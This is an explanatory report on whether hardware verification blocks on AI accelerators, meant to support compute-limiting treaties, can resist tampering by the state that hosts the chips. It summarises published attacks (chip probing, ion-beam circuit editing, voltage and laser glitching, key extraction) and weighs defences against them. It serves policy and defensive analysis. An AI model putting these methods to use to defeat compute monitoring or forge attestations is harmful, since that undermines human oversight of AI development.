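# Can on-chip AI verification withstand physical tampering by states?

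## What does an on-chip verification block do, and why would its owner attack it?

An on-chip verification block is a circuit or component on a processor built for artificial intelligence (AI) that measures, reports or restricts what the processor does. Researchers have proposed such blocks so that states could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement, such as one limiting the computation used to train any one model. Each state would rely on signed reports from the other's chips, without needing to see the other's models or code.

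The processors concerned are accelerators, which are chips for training AI models and for running finished ones (inference). Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that accelerators suit verification because they are physical objects, which can't be copied the way data and algorithms can, and because a handful of companies design and make them. It cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. A rule could therefore cover them and leave nearly all other electronics alone.

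Under a treaty of this kind, the host state holds the chips, and the counterpart, the other party to the agreement, relies on the block's reports to judge whether the host is complying. Because the chips are in its own buildings, a host state that means to break the agreement can have its engineers and laboratories work on the block for as long as the chip lasts.

### From die to rack

An accelerator starts as a die, a single piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The manufacturer mounts one or more dies next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and connects them through a layer of wiring called an interposer. The HBM holds the model's weights while the chip works on them. The finished assembly is called a package, and dies that share a package are called chiplets.

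Packages go onto boards, boards into trays and trays into racks. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes Nvidia's NVL72 system as an example. One unit combines two Blackwell accelerators, an ordinary processor (CPU) and two network cards. Each tray holds two units, and eighteen trays hold the system's 72 accelerators. Fast links called NVLink connect every accelerator to switches in separate trays. The network cards connect the system to the rest of the data centre, and a management controller on its own network monitors the hardware.

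A verification block could sit at almost any of these levels.

| Place | What the block could observe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On the accelerator's die | The chip's internal state, through signals that never leave the silicon | The manufacturer must change the design, which takes years |
| In a separate chiplet | Data on its way in and out of the compute die | Space is tight, and any delay slows the accelerator |
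| In the HBM | Weights and other contents of memory | Memory makers are still trying to add processors there |
| In the network card | Traffic to the wider network and, by direct access, memory | NVLink traffic within the rack goes another way |
| In the management module | Power use and the state of the board | It lies off the main data path, so an attacker can fake its readings more easily |

The choice is largely between security and speed of deployment. A block on the die is hard to separate from the accelerator, and a manufacturer that prints both from the same mask cannot easily divert some chips before the block is added. But Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding such a block to all leading designs would take very roughly one to four years, and they allow another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop mattering for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. A replacement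 network card could be deployed much sooner, and on existing machines, but an attacker can try to separate it from the accelerator. For the strongest version they favour what they call an interlock, a block placed on the only path by which data and instructions enter the accelerator, so that the counterpart no longer has to trust what the accelerator reports about itself.

### One report, from measurement to check

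Suppose an agreement caps the computation in any training run. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues outline, a chip would produce its report roughly as follows.

1. Before the chip enters service, it generates a pair of mathematically linked keys. The secret one, the device key, stays in a protected module on the chip. The public one goes to the counterpart, which records the chip it belongs to.
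2. While the accelerator works, meters count something that tracks computation: clock cycles, arithmetic operations, bytes moved to and from memory, or energy. Clock cycles are fairly easy to count and hard to falsify. Several meters together give the counterpart a cross-check.
3. The counterpart sends a fresh random number, so that the host state cannot answer with an old report. The block combines this number with the meter readings and a record of the firmware (the chip's built-in low-level software), and signs the whole with the device key.
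4. The counterpart tests the signature with the public key. If anyone has changed a single digit since the signing, the test fails.

Such a signed statement of a device's identity and condition is called an attestation. One chip's attestation can't show whether a training run stayed under a ceiling. That requires a sum over thousands of chips, because each does only a small part of a large run. A 2023 US executive order, for example, required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An H100, Nvidia's leading accelerator of 2022, performs at most about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> eight-bit operations a second, so it would need about 1,600 years to do that many. The blocks could do the addition among themselves, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes, and disclose only that training a model took fewer operations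 than an agreed total.

### What the attacker is after

A valid signature shows only that the device key signed the reported numbers. It does not show that the key is still confined to the chip, that the meters counted correctly, or that the work ran on the chips that report. A host state can attack at each of these points.

The most direct attack is to steal the device key. The host state can then sign invented readings on an ordinary computer, and they will pass the counterpart's test. O'Gara and colleagues work through the case of location. A chip can show roughly where it is by signing replies to servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that returns within 10 milliseconds comes from at most 1,500 kilometres away. If the owner copies the key to a second device, that device can stay behind and answer the servers while the accelerator runs in another country.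 They conclude that the scheme depends on keys that a chip's owner cannot read.

An attacker can also leave the key in place and falsify the data it signs. If the attacker resets an operation counter, slows a meter or replaces the firmware that reads it, the block puts a genuine signature on a false number. If the block also restricts use, the attacker might raise the cap on how many chips can work together, or cut the circuit that slows the accelerator when its permission runs out.

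The host state's remaining option is to route work around the block. It could use undeclared accelerators, split a training run among several sites, or pad the run with irrelevant calculations so that it no longer looks like AI training. It could also avoid a restricted direct link between accelerators by sending data through their host CPUs, at some loss of speed. None of this requires opening a chip, but combining it with tampering is more troubling. In one common training method, separate groups of accelerators work on different portions of the data and then share averaged gradients, the corrections to be made to the model's weights. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices could carry those averages between clusters that the host state has declared to be separate. The attacker would then need to tamper with only a few machines to use all of them together.

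The number of chips an attacker must break matters for the other aims too. Each device key belongs to one chip, so stealing a key lets the attacker fake reports only for that chip. Petrie and Aarne observe that an attacker who wants confidential data may need to break only a single device, whereas one trying to escape a licensing limit may have to modify thousands or millions. A successful laboratory attack on one chip is therefore weak evidence of a threat to a treaty until someone works out the cost of repeating it.

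### The owner as suspect

Most chip security protects the device's owner. O'Gara and colleagues describe a field that developed to protect users' privacy and secrets from outsiders who want to steal data or take over a machine. Such an owner helps by keeping strangers away from the hardware, installing updates and reporting break-ins. A host state under suspicion has no reason to do any of this, and it can study its own chips for as long as it likes.

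Some commercial devices are already secured against the person holding them. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a study by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the examples of iPhones that refuse unauthorised applications and video games that use a security chip to stop cheating. These precedents are encouraging but limited, because the adversary is a customer or a player with little to gain. Aarne, Fist and Withers caution that companies do not typically design commercial versions of this security to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

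How much protection is enough depends on what the attacker will spend and whether he minds being caught. Aarne, Fist and Withers distinguish three settings:

- **Minimally adversarial:** attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery.
- **Covertly adversarial:** attackers will commit substantial resources but still want to avoid being caught.
- **Openly adversarial:** attackers will spend very large sums and do not care who finds out.

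For a state whose treaty compliance is being verified, Petrie and Aarne assume the covert setting, because breaking the agreement openly would reveal the violation to the counterpart. They expect that a state could still assign hundreds of specialists to a secret programme, and they cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud, in which dozens of employees helped modify cars to pass tests. A state that has abandoned secrecy could assign thousands.

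Claims about a chip's defences need the same care. The terms below come from O'Gara and colleagues, except the last, which they call "tamper-respondent".

- **Tamper-proof:** tampering is impossible within the capabilities and budget of any relevant attacker.
- **Tamper-resistant:** tampering costs more than some relevant attackers can pay, but not all of them.
- **Tamper-evident:** tampering remains possible, but an inspector can notice it quickly and cheaply.
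- **Tamper-responsive:** the device reacts when it detects tampering, for instance by deleting its keys.

Whether a chip is tamper-proof or only tamper-resistant depends on which attackers are considered. A chip could be tamper-proof when the only attackers are companies, but merely tamper-resistant once a state is included. Petrie and colleagues call for a "tamper-proof" enclosure around the accelerator and its verification block, one that holds even against states. This is best read as a goal.

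### Checking past use and limiting future use

An agreement might require the block only to report what the accelerator has done, or also to prevent it from doing certain things, and these functions place very different demands on the hardware.

For reporting, Petrie and Aarne hold that tamper evidence is sufficient, provided that nobody could tamper with many devices undetected. The counterpart needs a good chance of discovering an attack, through an inspection or through reports that stop arriving, but does not need to stop it as it happens. The host state needs to know about that chance in advance. A tamper response can help modestly. In the design of Petrie and colleagues, breaching the enclosure wipes the device key, so the chip can no longer sign anything, and the missing reports give the counterpart reason to investigate.

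A verification block could also limit future use. One proposal is an operating licence, a digital permit signed by a regulator that unlocks a set amount of computation on one chip. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until a new licence arrives. The licence carries the chip's identity, so no other chip can use it, and a serial number that must keep rising, so the owner cannot use it twice. This works against an owner who cannot tamper with the circuit that reads the licence. But a host state that has decided to leave the treaty can attack that circuit openly, and evidence of tampering then does not help the counterpart, because the accelerators are already running without limits. Petrie and Aarne conclude that enforcement needs a response that permanently disables the accelerator before the attacker can get past the block. Wiping the device key would not be enough, since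 a chip that cannot sign reports can still train models.

Relying on later discovery works only if the counterpart can still do something useful when it finds out. O'Gara and colleagues warn that secret evasion could bring significant economic or military advantages. If a forbidden training run takes three months and the next inspection is six months away, the model will exist by the time anyone sees the broken seal. Whether tamper evidence is enough therefore depends partly on how often inspectors come and how long a violation takes to produce an advantage.

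### What exists at the end of 2026

Several of the components are already on the market. Nvidia's accelerators offer confidential computing, which runs a workload in a protected environment and lets the hardware attest to the software loaded there. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne described this as an early-access release limited to a single server node and noted that Nvidia did not claim it was secure against sophisticated physical tampering. They also mention an early prototype of a verification block, which works from high-resolution power measurements.

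Location checks have moved fastest, because the United States wants to stop smugglers from taking restricted chips to China. Nvidia's tool for this is Fleet Intelligence, generally available since May 2026. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it is a software agent that customers install on their servers. It reads data from the last three generations of accelerators and adds cryptographic attestation on the newest two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require all "neoclouds" (firms that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use the tool. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

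That is a large deployment of attestation, but it falls well short of a verification block that a rival state could rely on. The agent reports only if the customer has installed it. Weeks before the new requirement, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* noted that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reported that the company also maintains its GPUs contain no remote off switch or built-in tracker. The system can therefore reveal a diverted chip but cannot shut it down. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates location checks based on signal delay as highly effective but novel, and says that export checks in general detect violations and leave enforcement to investigators.

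In early December 2026, a legal mandate was close in the United States but not yet in force. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. On 3 December the last congressional leader whose approval it needed agreed to put it into the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still had to pass that bill, as they have every year for half a century. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government of suspected diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called such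 tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

The act is an export rule, which one state imposes on its own companies. It concerns where a chip is, whereas a ceiling on training would require knowing what the chip computes. No agreement between states yet calls for a verification block. Avellar and Grunewald wrote in September 2026 that such agreements "may become necessary", and they recommend export checks partly as a chance to test the methods before any such agreement.

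## What can a state laboratory read or change by opening a chip?

Chipmakers take their own products apart to find out why some fail, which is called failure analysis. The machines they use are also the main tools for invasive attacks, which open a chip's package and read or alter the silicon inside. A state with a semiconductor industry will already have these machines and people trained to use them.

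A host state would usually need the chip to work after the laboratory has opened it. Each device key authenticates only one chip, so a laboratory that destroys an accelerator while extracting its key can forge reports only for a chip that no longer runs. The state must either extract the key without destroying the accelerator, or change the circuits of a working one so that its meters or limits fail. It can still destroy a few other chips to study them.

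### The laboratory's methods

| Method | What it yields | Equipment and skill | Does the chip survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decapping | Access to the bare die | Simple chemistry or grinding, practised hands | Usually, with care |
| Imaging and reverse engineering | A map of the circuits | Optical and electron microscopes, months of expert work | No |
| Microprobing | Data passing along a wire | Probe station, often an ion beam to reach the wire | Often, at least long enough to read it |
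| Focused-ion-beam editing | Cut or added connections | Ion-beam workstation, skilled operator, a map of the circuits | Sometimes; every edit risks damage |
| Optical probing through the back | Values in transistors and memory cells | Laser-scanning microscope, control of the chip's inputs | Yes |

Decapping removes the package around the die. To find the verification block, the laboratory then strips a sample chip layer by layer, photographs each layer and assembles the pictures into a map of wires and transistors. Reverse engineers use the map to work out what each circuit does. The process destroys the sample, but the map applies to every chip of the same design.

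Small features make the map less reliable. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) describes an earlier project that compared images of chips with their designs to find malicious changes. Chips from the smallest process generation accounted for most false alarms and all the missed changes. A state could avoid much of the mapping work if its spies obtained the design files.

In microprobing, an operator lowers a fine needle onto a wire and records the signals that pass while the chip runs. If the wire lies under others, the operator can dig down to it with a focused ion beam (FIB), a narrow beam of charged atoms, usually gallium, that can mill material away or deposit new metal and insulator. The operator can also use the FIB to cut connections or make new ones. Chip designers use the same technique to test a correction on a prototype before paying for a new set of masks.

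Optical probing needs no physical contact. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a laser can shine through the back of the die, and the reflected light varies slightly with the electrical state of the transistors. Most high-performance chips, including accelerators, come in a flip-chip package, in which the die lies face down with its wiring towards the board and its bare back towards the cooler. ASM International, the materials engineers' society, noted in 2019 that an attacker can optically probe a flip-chip without decapping it (removing package material to expose the die).

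The methods also differ in how much evidence they leave. *Physical Attacks on Tamper Resistance* (2011), a workshop presentation, says that invasive attacks have "almost unlimited capabilities" to extract information but leave evidence or even destroy the device. A purely optical attack on a flip-chip may leave no mark on the silicon, which would be a problem for a treaty that relies on inspectors to find signs of tampering.

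### Published attacks

In February 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky, a former US Army computer-security specialist, publicly showed how he had read the secrets stored in an Infineon security chip. The chip was from the SLE 66PE family, which Infineon also used for Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), the chips that protect encryption keys in many personal computers. *Deconstructing a 'Secure' Processor* (Tarnovsky, 2010) describes the security processors of the time as having features smaller than 220 nanometres and at least four metal layers.

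Tarnovsky began by buying chips in bulk for pennies apiece and breaking them to map their circuits. Infineon had covered the circuits with a fine wire mesh that disabled the chip if the mesh was broken. He traced the mesh and used an ion beam to bridge its wires so he could open holes in it without interrupting the circuit. He then placed a needle on the bus (the shared wires that carry data) next to the processor core. The memories were encrypted, but the core can run only unencrypted instructions, so he could read everything at that point. CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked* adds that he also had to get past traps in the chip's software.

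Tarnovsky's project took six months and would have cost about $200,000 commercially, according to Redmond Magazine's *Black Hat* (2010), though *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip* (Wilson, 2010) puts the time at about nine months. Tarnovsky said he then needed six or seven hours to get into another chip of the same type. Infineon replied that it had known such an attack was possible and considered the risk manageable, because the attacker still gets only one computer at a time. That answer is reasonable for a maker of office equipment but less reassuring when one customer owns all the chips and has a national laboratory.

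Tarnovsky went in through the front of the die. Three years later, he co-authored *Breaking and entering through the silicon* (Helfmeier, Nedospasov et al., 2013), which covers attacks from the back. Designers bury sensitive signals under many layers of metal, but those layers only obstruct an attacker who comes from the front, according to the abstract of a talk Nedospasov gave to the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association (2013). From the back, an attacker can reach wires and even single transistors with needles, electron beams or lasers, and can set or reset fuses. The abstract says chipmakers could do little about such attacks at the time. Changes to fuses are a particular concern for a verification block, because chips often keep permanent settings and keys in them.

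*On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing* (Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues, 2017) then showed that an attacker need not cut the chip at all. The attack was on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic the customer sets by loading a file called a bitstream. Manufacturers encrypt this file to protect the design inside it. Tajik and colleagues pointed a failure-analysis microscope at the back of an ordinary commercial FPGA, a Xilinx Kintex 7 made on a 28-nanometre process. They located the decryption circuit and read the decrypted data as it came out. The optical analysis and reverse engineering took less than ten working days. Slides published by NIST, the US standards institute, describe the attack as non-destructive and without a footprint.

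The microscope could only resolve details of about one micrometre, some 36 times the 28 nanometres in the name of the process. Tajik and colleagues set out to refute many engineers' assumption that this limit kept small transistors safe from optical attack. One explanation is that the parts an attacker cares about can be much larger than the process name suggests. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) gives an example from a 20-nanometre FPGA. Each memory cell that held the encryption key measured about 2.8 by 3.1 micrometres, because the designers had made the cells large to save battery power. The researchers could tell the cells apart with a laser, and they took their measurements with the main power supply switched off.

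Kiyan, Renkes and colleagues (2024) extended the optical method in *Sensitive Data Extraction by Optical Probing of Scan Chains*, reading data from the test circuits that link a chip's registers even when the chip restricted its test mode. Monfared, Mitard and colleagues (2024) wrote in *LaserEscape* that optical probing takes "a matter of days", even for an attacker who knows little about the chip.

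### What changes on a modern accelerator

These targets were all far simpler than a data-centre accelerator. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and more than a dozen layers of wiring, and it draws hundreds of watts. O'Gara and colleagues expect smaller features and extra metal layers to make a particular security circuit harder for attackers to find and reach. They also report that electron microscopes and ion beams are getting cheaper.

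Optical probing is limited by its resolution. An attacker may not need high resolution to read a key held in large cells, but to follow the ordinary logic of a meter or counter on a modern process, he would have to separate signals only tens of nanometres apart. Electron beams can do this. According to a project description from the DFG, Germany's research funding agency, researchers had already probed 120-nanometre chips through the back with an electron beam and had used the method to locate faults on a 10-nanometre chip. The project's aim was to find out whether the method would also work as an attack. Asadizanjani (2024), in *Electron Beam Probing (EBP)*, argues that an attacker could also use inspection tools built to debug chips below 7 nanometres to look for keys.

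Backside power delivery may be a more serious obstacle. This new design moves the power wiring from the front of the die to the back, where it covers the surface that attackers look through in optical attacks. Electronics360's *Debugging backside power delivery* (2025) reports that the dense metal blocks traditional failure-analysis techniques. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell accelerators don't use backside power delivery, so a verification block on one of those chips would not have this protection.

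The obstacle will probably not last, because chipmakers have to debug these chips too. At a single failure-analysis conference in November 2025, *Die Level Fault Isolation* (Ke, Tsai and Lin, 2025) presented electron-beam probing of a device made on A16, a process with backside power from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. *Comprehensive Fault Isolation Technologies for the Gate-All-Around Transistor and Backside Power Delivery* (Senger, Posada and colleagues, 2025) covered the same problem for Intel. A third talk, *Effective Fault Isolation Beyond 2nm Programmable Logic by Dynamic ELITE* (2025), described how to find a fault on a 2-nanometre chip from the heat it gives off and then strip the chip down through the power metal. The trade magazine *Electronic Device Failure Analysis* (2026) mentions infrared detectors that give better images of such chips but cost more.

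These engineers had advantages that an attacker might lack. The 2-nanometre team used purpose-written test patterns and a direct connection to the test equipment. They were also looking for a defect, which is easier than reading a 256-bit key without a mistake. Their results show that signals can be observed behind backside metal, but do not yet show that a hostile laboratory could read a secret there.

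Packaging gives the defender limited protection. High-bandwidth memory sits beside the compute die and leaves its back uncovered, so it would hide a verification block only if the block were inside the memory stack. Splitting a processor into chiplets can help the attacker, because the links between dies need comparatively large driver circuits. *Evaluating Vulnerability of Chiplet-Based Systems to Contactless Probing Techniques* (2024) used a laser to map those drivers on AMD's VU9P, a chiplet-based FPGA, and found them easier to probe. A designer would therefore do better to keep unencrypted readings and keys within one die.

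A laser microscope needs a clear view of the surface that normally carries the cooler, and without a cooler an accelerator at full load would soon overheat. The laboratory can avoid this problem if the verification block works while the rest of the chip is idle, or if the key can be read with the power off.

An attacker who wants to make physical contact with a chip's wires from the back must also keep the chip working. van der Biezen (2024), in a thesis written with the Netherlands Forensic Institute, tried to connect a probe to a chip's lowest wires through its silicon. Each step proved possible, but too few chips survived the whole sequence. Police who want the data on a suspect's phone have only one chip, so a low survival rate rules the method out for them. A state with thousands of accelerators can practise, but its chips are declared, so it must explain each one it breaks.

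There appears to be no public test of how these effects balance out on a real accelerator. No published study seems to describe extracting a device key from a current data-centre accelerator by invasive or optical means, or editing the logic of one and then running it. O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing protections against tampering had not been extensively tested on high-performance AI chips, and suggested FPGAs as a substitute if chip designers would not cooperate. *Spying Across Chiplets* (2026) found that earlier research on packages with several dies mostly stopped at analysing threats. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026), a survey, says that most if not all physical attacks on language-model systems so far used ordinary processors, but considers attacks on chiplet-based systems equally realistic. Military and intelligence laboratories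 may well know more than has been published.

### Shields, sensors and encryption

Chip designers have three common defences on the die, and Tarnovsky's target had all of them:

- **Shields** are meshes of fine wires over the circuits. The chip checks that signals still pass through the mesh and shuts down if they do not.
- **Light sensors** react when someone removes the package and exposes the die.
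- **Encrypted storage** keeps memory contents, and sometimes the data on internal buses, unreadable to a probe.

All three defenses slow the attacker, and security chips have improved since 2010. But each has a weakness that better manufacturing does not fix. A shield on the front does not stop an attack through the back. Sensors and active shields need electricity, so a laboratory can cut into the chip while it is off and try to disable them before restoring power. And a chip has to decrypt data before using it. Tarnovsky read instructions at the core, and Tajik and colleagues read the bitstream as it left the decryption circuit, so neither had to break the encryption.

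Researchers have started to protect the back of the chip as well. Miki, Nagata and colleagues (2020), in *Si-Backside Protection Circuits Against Physical Security Attacks on Flip-Chip Devices*, put a metal shield on the back of a cryptographic chip made on a 130-nanometre process. An accelerator would be harder to protect this way because the shield must not obstruct cooling. Monfared and colleagues propose circuits that detect a probing laser and respond to it. These circuits could work against an attack on a running chip, but not against one that reads stored keys with the power off. A designer can also have the chip derive its key from random manufacturing variations each time it starts, so that no copy is stored while the power is off.

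### Thousands of small blocks

If an accelerator has only one verification block, the laboratory only has to attack that block. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of these blocks across the accelerator instead. Each would control a small but necessary operation nearby, such as adding two numbers or routing data left or right. If even a few of these operations went wrong, the accelerator's results would be useless.

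Each block enforces its own operating licence. The block's allowance is zero when the chip powers on, so it prevents the operation it controls until it receives a valid licence. To stop the owner from reusing an old licence, the block generates a long random number for each new one, and the licensing authority signs a licence for that number only. The block checks the signature against a public key wired permanently into its circuit.

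The signature check takes up most of the space. A compact circuit for it needs about 9,000 logic gates, and at four transistors a gate Petrie arrives at just under 40,000 transistors for a whole block. The share of an H100 taken up by 10,000 blocks is then:

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.005, or 0.5%

This figure is a share of the transistors. It equals the share of the die's area only if the blocks are packed as densely as the rest of the chip, and it excludes the wiring that carries numbers and licences to and from the blocks.

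Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, objects that the budget "appears tight" once designers harden the blocks. This would require fault-injection detectors, cryptographic circuits whose timing reveals nothing, and random masking to hide secrets from anyone measuring the chip's power use. Ansari bases this on experience with smartcards and payment terminals, where such protection takes up considerable area, but gives no measurement for Petrie's design. He also points out that the blocks are spread across the chip and exposed, with no single protected boundary around them.

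His objection is about the number of transistors more than feasibility. If hardening made every block ten times larger, 10,000 of them would take 5% of the transistors, which a chipmaker would certainly resist. But 1,000 of the larger blocks would fit in the original 0.5%, and an attacker would still have a thousand targets. Some of the hardening may also be unnecessary. Petrie's main design stores only a public key, so the blocks contain no secret that an attacker could steal by probing or measuring power, though they would still need fault detectors.

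A block that reports on past use lacks that advantage, because it needs a secret key, which an attacker could steal without touching the other blocks' circuits. Petrie suggests that later versions could keep a signed log of the chip's work, with each block vouching for the operations it allowed. Ansari's point about hardening would then apply in full. So the proposal strengthens limits on future use more than it strengthens reports on past use, and most treaty verification would depend on reports.

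### Is editing the logic hard even for a state?

Petrie designed the blocks mainly against a secret, non-state project with a budget of about $1 billion, and treats an openly hostile state as the more ambitious case. Some supporters of on-chip verification go further and say that changing a chip's logic without breaking the chip is hard even for a state. The online post *Putting the “verifier” on the same chip as the GPU* attributes one version of this claim to two unnamed chip engineers, formerly or currently at Apple and Intel, and an unnamed security generalist. The post presents no test, and uses "hard" to mean hard enough that a state would attack in some other way.

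The claim looks weak for a single edit. Firms sell circuit editing as a service, and a participant in the discussion who supervises research on these attacks estimates that an edit costs less than $1,000. That covers under an hour on an ion-beam machine, which rents for $100 to $350 an hour, and about a day of preparation. The preparation time comes from work on the RP2350, a cheap microcontroller, so an accelerator would probably take longer. The estimate also leaves out the months needed to find the right wire. Even so, a state could easily afford a hundred times as much.

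Process names stopped matching physical dimensions long ago, and the finest wires on a "5-nanometre" chip are spaced tens of nanometres apart. Petrie's first defence against editing, that common gallium beams cannot resolve the features of chips below 7 nanometres, is therefore not very convincing. The same participant puts the resolution limit at about 7 nanometres for gallium beams and 1 to 2 for helium beams, which cost three to five times as much. He would enter from the back, which he says is unprotected on almost all current chips.

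The number of blocks is a much better defence. Petrie estimates that an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the logic they control. With 10,000 blocks, that means more than 5,000 edits. At an hour each, one machine would need about seven months to alter a single accelerator, which would cost between $500,000 and $1.75 million at the rental prices above. Each edit also adds to the risk of damage. If every edit had a 99.9% chance of leaving the chip intact, and the edits were independent, the chip's chance of surviving 5,000 of them would be 0.999<sup>5,000</sup>, or about 0.7%. A state could buy more machines to work faster, but at that rate of damage it would still lose nearly every chip.

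This arithmetic assumes that the attacker finds no shortcut, such as a component on which many blocks depend. Tampering with the wires that distribute licences would not provide one, since each block checks what it receives. But Petrie also describes blocks that use no random numbers and instead count used licences in antifuses, tiny links that a high voltage changes permanently. Several blocks might share one source for that voltage, and he concedes that an attacker may be able to disable it. The counters would then stop advancing, so one edit might let old licences work again in a whole group of blocks. He recommends mixing several designs on each chip, which would limit the damage, and auditing the layout to check that no useful path through the chip avoids the blocks.

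The participant who made these estimates thinks such edits are feasible, but he calls changing the logic of an H100 the most advanced invasive attack he can think of. He thinks reading out the secret key used for authentication would be simpler. A separate security chip on the H100's circuit board checks the firmware, and he thinks replacing that chip with a counterfeit would be simpler still, since it leaves the accelerator's silicon alone.

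## Can the block be deceived without altering its silicon?

A host state may be able to steal a device key or falsify a report without an ion beam or a laser microscope. A running chip depends on a steady power supply, gives off electromagnetic signals and exchanges data with the chips around it. Attackers have exploited all three, often with equipment a hobbyist could buy.

| Attack | What the attacker does | What is at risk in a report | Access needed |
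|---|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | Disturbs the running chip so that it makes a useful error | The firmware check, the meter readings and, through these, the device key | The circuit board for voltage, the top of the package for electromagnetic pulses, the bare die for lasers |
| Side channel | Measures power use or emissions while the chip handles a secret | The device key, each time the block signs | The board, or the space just above the chip |
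| Bus attack | Places a device on the wires between chips to read or redirect data | Any key, reading or code that leaves the die | A memory slot or other connector |

In each case the false report still passes the counterpart's signature test.

### A $42 attack on AMD's security processor

A processor computes correctly only within certain limits of voltage, temperature, clock speed and electromagnetic interference. A brief disturbance of the voltage, called a glitch, such as a momentary drop below the limit, may make the processor skip an instruction or misread a value. Many such errors crash the processor, but if it skips the instruction that rejects unauthorised firmware, an attacker can run their own firmware on it.

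Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, attacked the AMD Secure Processor with a voltage glitch. This small, separate core inside AMD's Epyc server processors holds secret keys and signs attestations, so it does much of what a verification block would do. When the server starts, permanent code in the core loads a public key from a memory chip on the board, checks that the key is AMD's, and uses it to check the rest of the firmware. The researchers put their own key on the memory chip and briefly lowered the core's voltage during the check. When the resulting error fell in the right place, the core accepted their key and ran their code.

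The equipment cost about $42: $30 for a microcontroller and $12 for a device to rewrite the memory chip. Most attempts failed, but the microcontroller restarted the machine and tried again about every three seconds. On each model, the first success took less than six hours of automated searching. Once the researchers had narrowed down the timing, a success took an average of 13.5 minutes on the oldest of the three processor generations they tested and 46.5 minutes on the newest. These were all the generations on the market that supported AMD's protection for cloud customers' data.

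The researchers then read out the secrets from which the core derives its attestation keys. In the newest generation, AMD had made the key depend on the firmware version, so that customers could refuse reports from outdated firmware. This did not help, because the researchers' code could claim the highest possible version number. From the secrets for that version, the researchers could calculate the chip's key for every other version. AMD acknowledged the findings but gave no official statement.

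For cloud customers, one stolen key is a serious problem. An attacker can buy any AMD server processor, extract its key at home and use it to vouch for a machine somewhere else. A treaty would be less exposed to this, because each device key vouches for only one registered chip. But repeating the attack is cheap. If an accelerator's block were as weak as the newest of these AMD processors, 100 sets of equipment costing $4,200 could extract 100,000 keys in about 32 days:

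100,000 × 46.5 minutes ÷ 100 = 46,500 minutes, or 32 days

This leaves out the labour of connecting the equipment to each board. All the chips would still work afterwards, whereas thousands of ion-beam edits would probably ruin them.

### Five ways into the RP2350

AMD's processor had no effective defence against glitches. Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, built glitch detectors into its cheap RP2350 microcontroller. In August 2024 the company challenged people to get past them, offering $10,000 to the first person to read a secret value stored permanently in the chip. Nobody managed it within the month, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year.

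Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* describes four successful contest entries, each of which earned the full $20,000 prize. Hextree, a security team the company had commissioned to test the chip, found a fifth method outside the contest.

| Who | Method | Result | Remedy offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | A brief cut in the power to the memory that holds the chip's permanent settings | The chip misread its settings and started with debugging allowed, so he could read the secret | None for existing chips |
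| Marius Muench | A voltage glitch that made the chip skip an instruction during a restart | The chip ran his unsigned code | Switch off the restart feature he used |
| Kévin Courdesses | A laser pulse on the back of the die, after he ground away part of the package | The chip checked the signature of one program and ran another | None for existing chips |
| IOActive | An ion beam, with an imaging technique that shows differences in charge | The team read stored bits from the die, two cells at a time | Store every bit next to its opposite |
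| Hextree | Two electromagnetic pulses during start-up | The chip failed to lock part of its memory, which exposed the keys | Switch off the USB start-up mode |

IOActive's entry was an invasive attack that used a standard failure-analysis method. Raspberry Pi describes it as an almost complete demonstration. The method currently shows whether at least one of two neighbouring cells holds a 1, and an attacker would need to do extra work on each bit to tell the cells apart. The memory is made of antifuses, which many chips use to store keys because engineers consider them hard to read. IOActive believes the method applies to antifuse memories in general, but had not tested any others.

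The other attacks are more relevant to a block that already has fault defences. Hextree found that the glitch detectors caught many voltage glitches at their most sensitive setting, but missed enough to make an attack feasible. Electromagnetic and laser pulses disturb only a small part of the chip, so they could avoid the detectors altogether.

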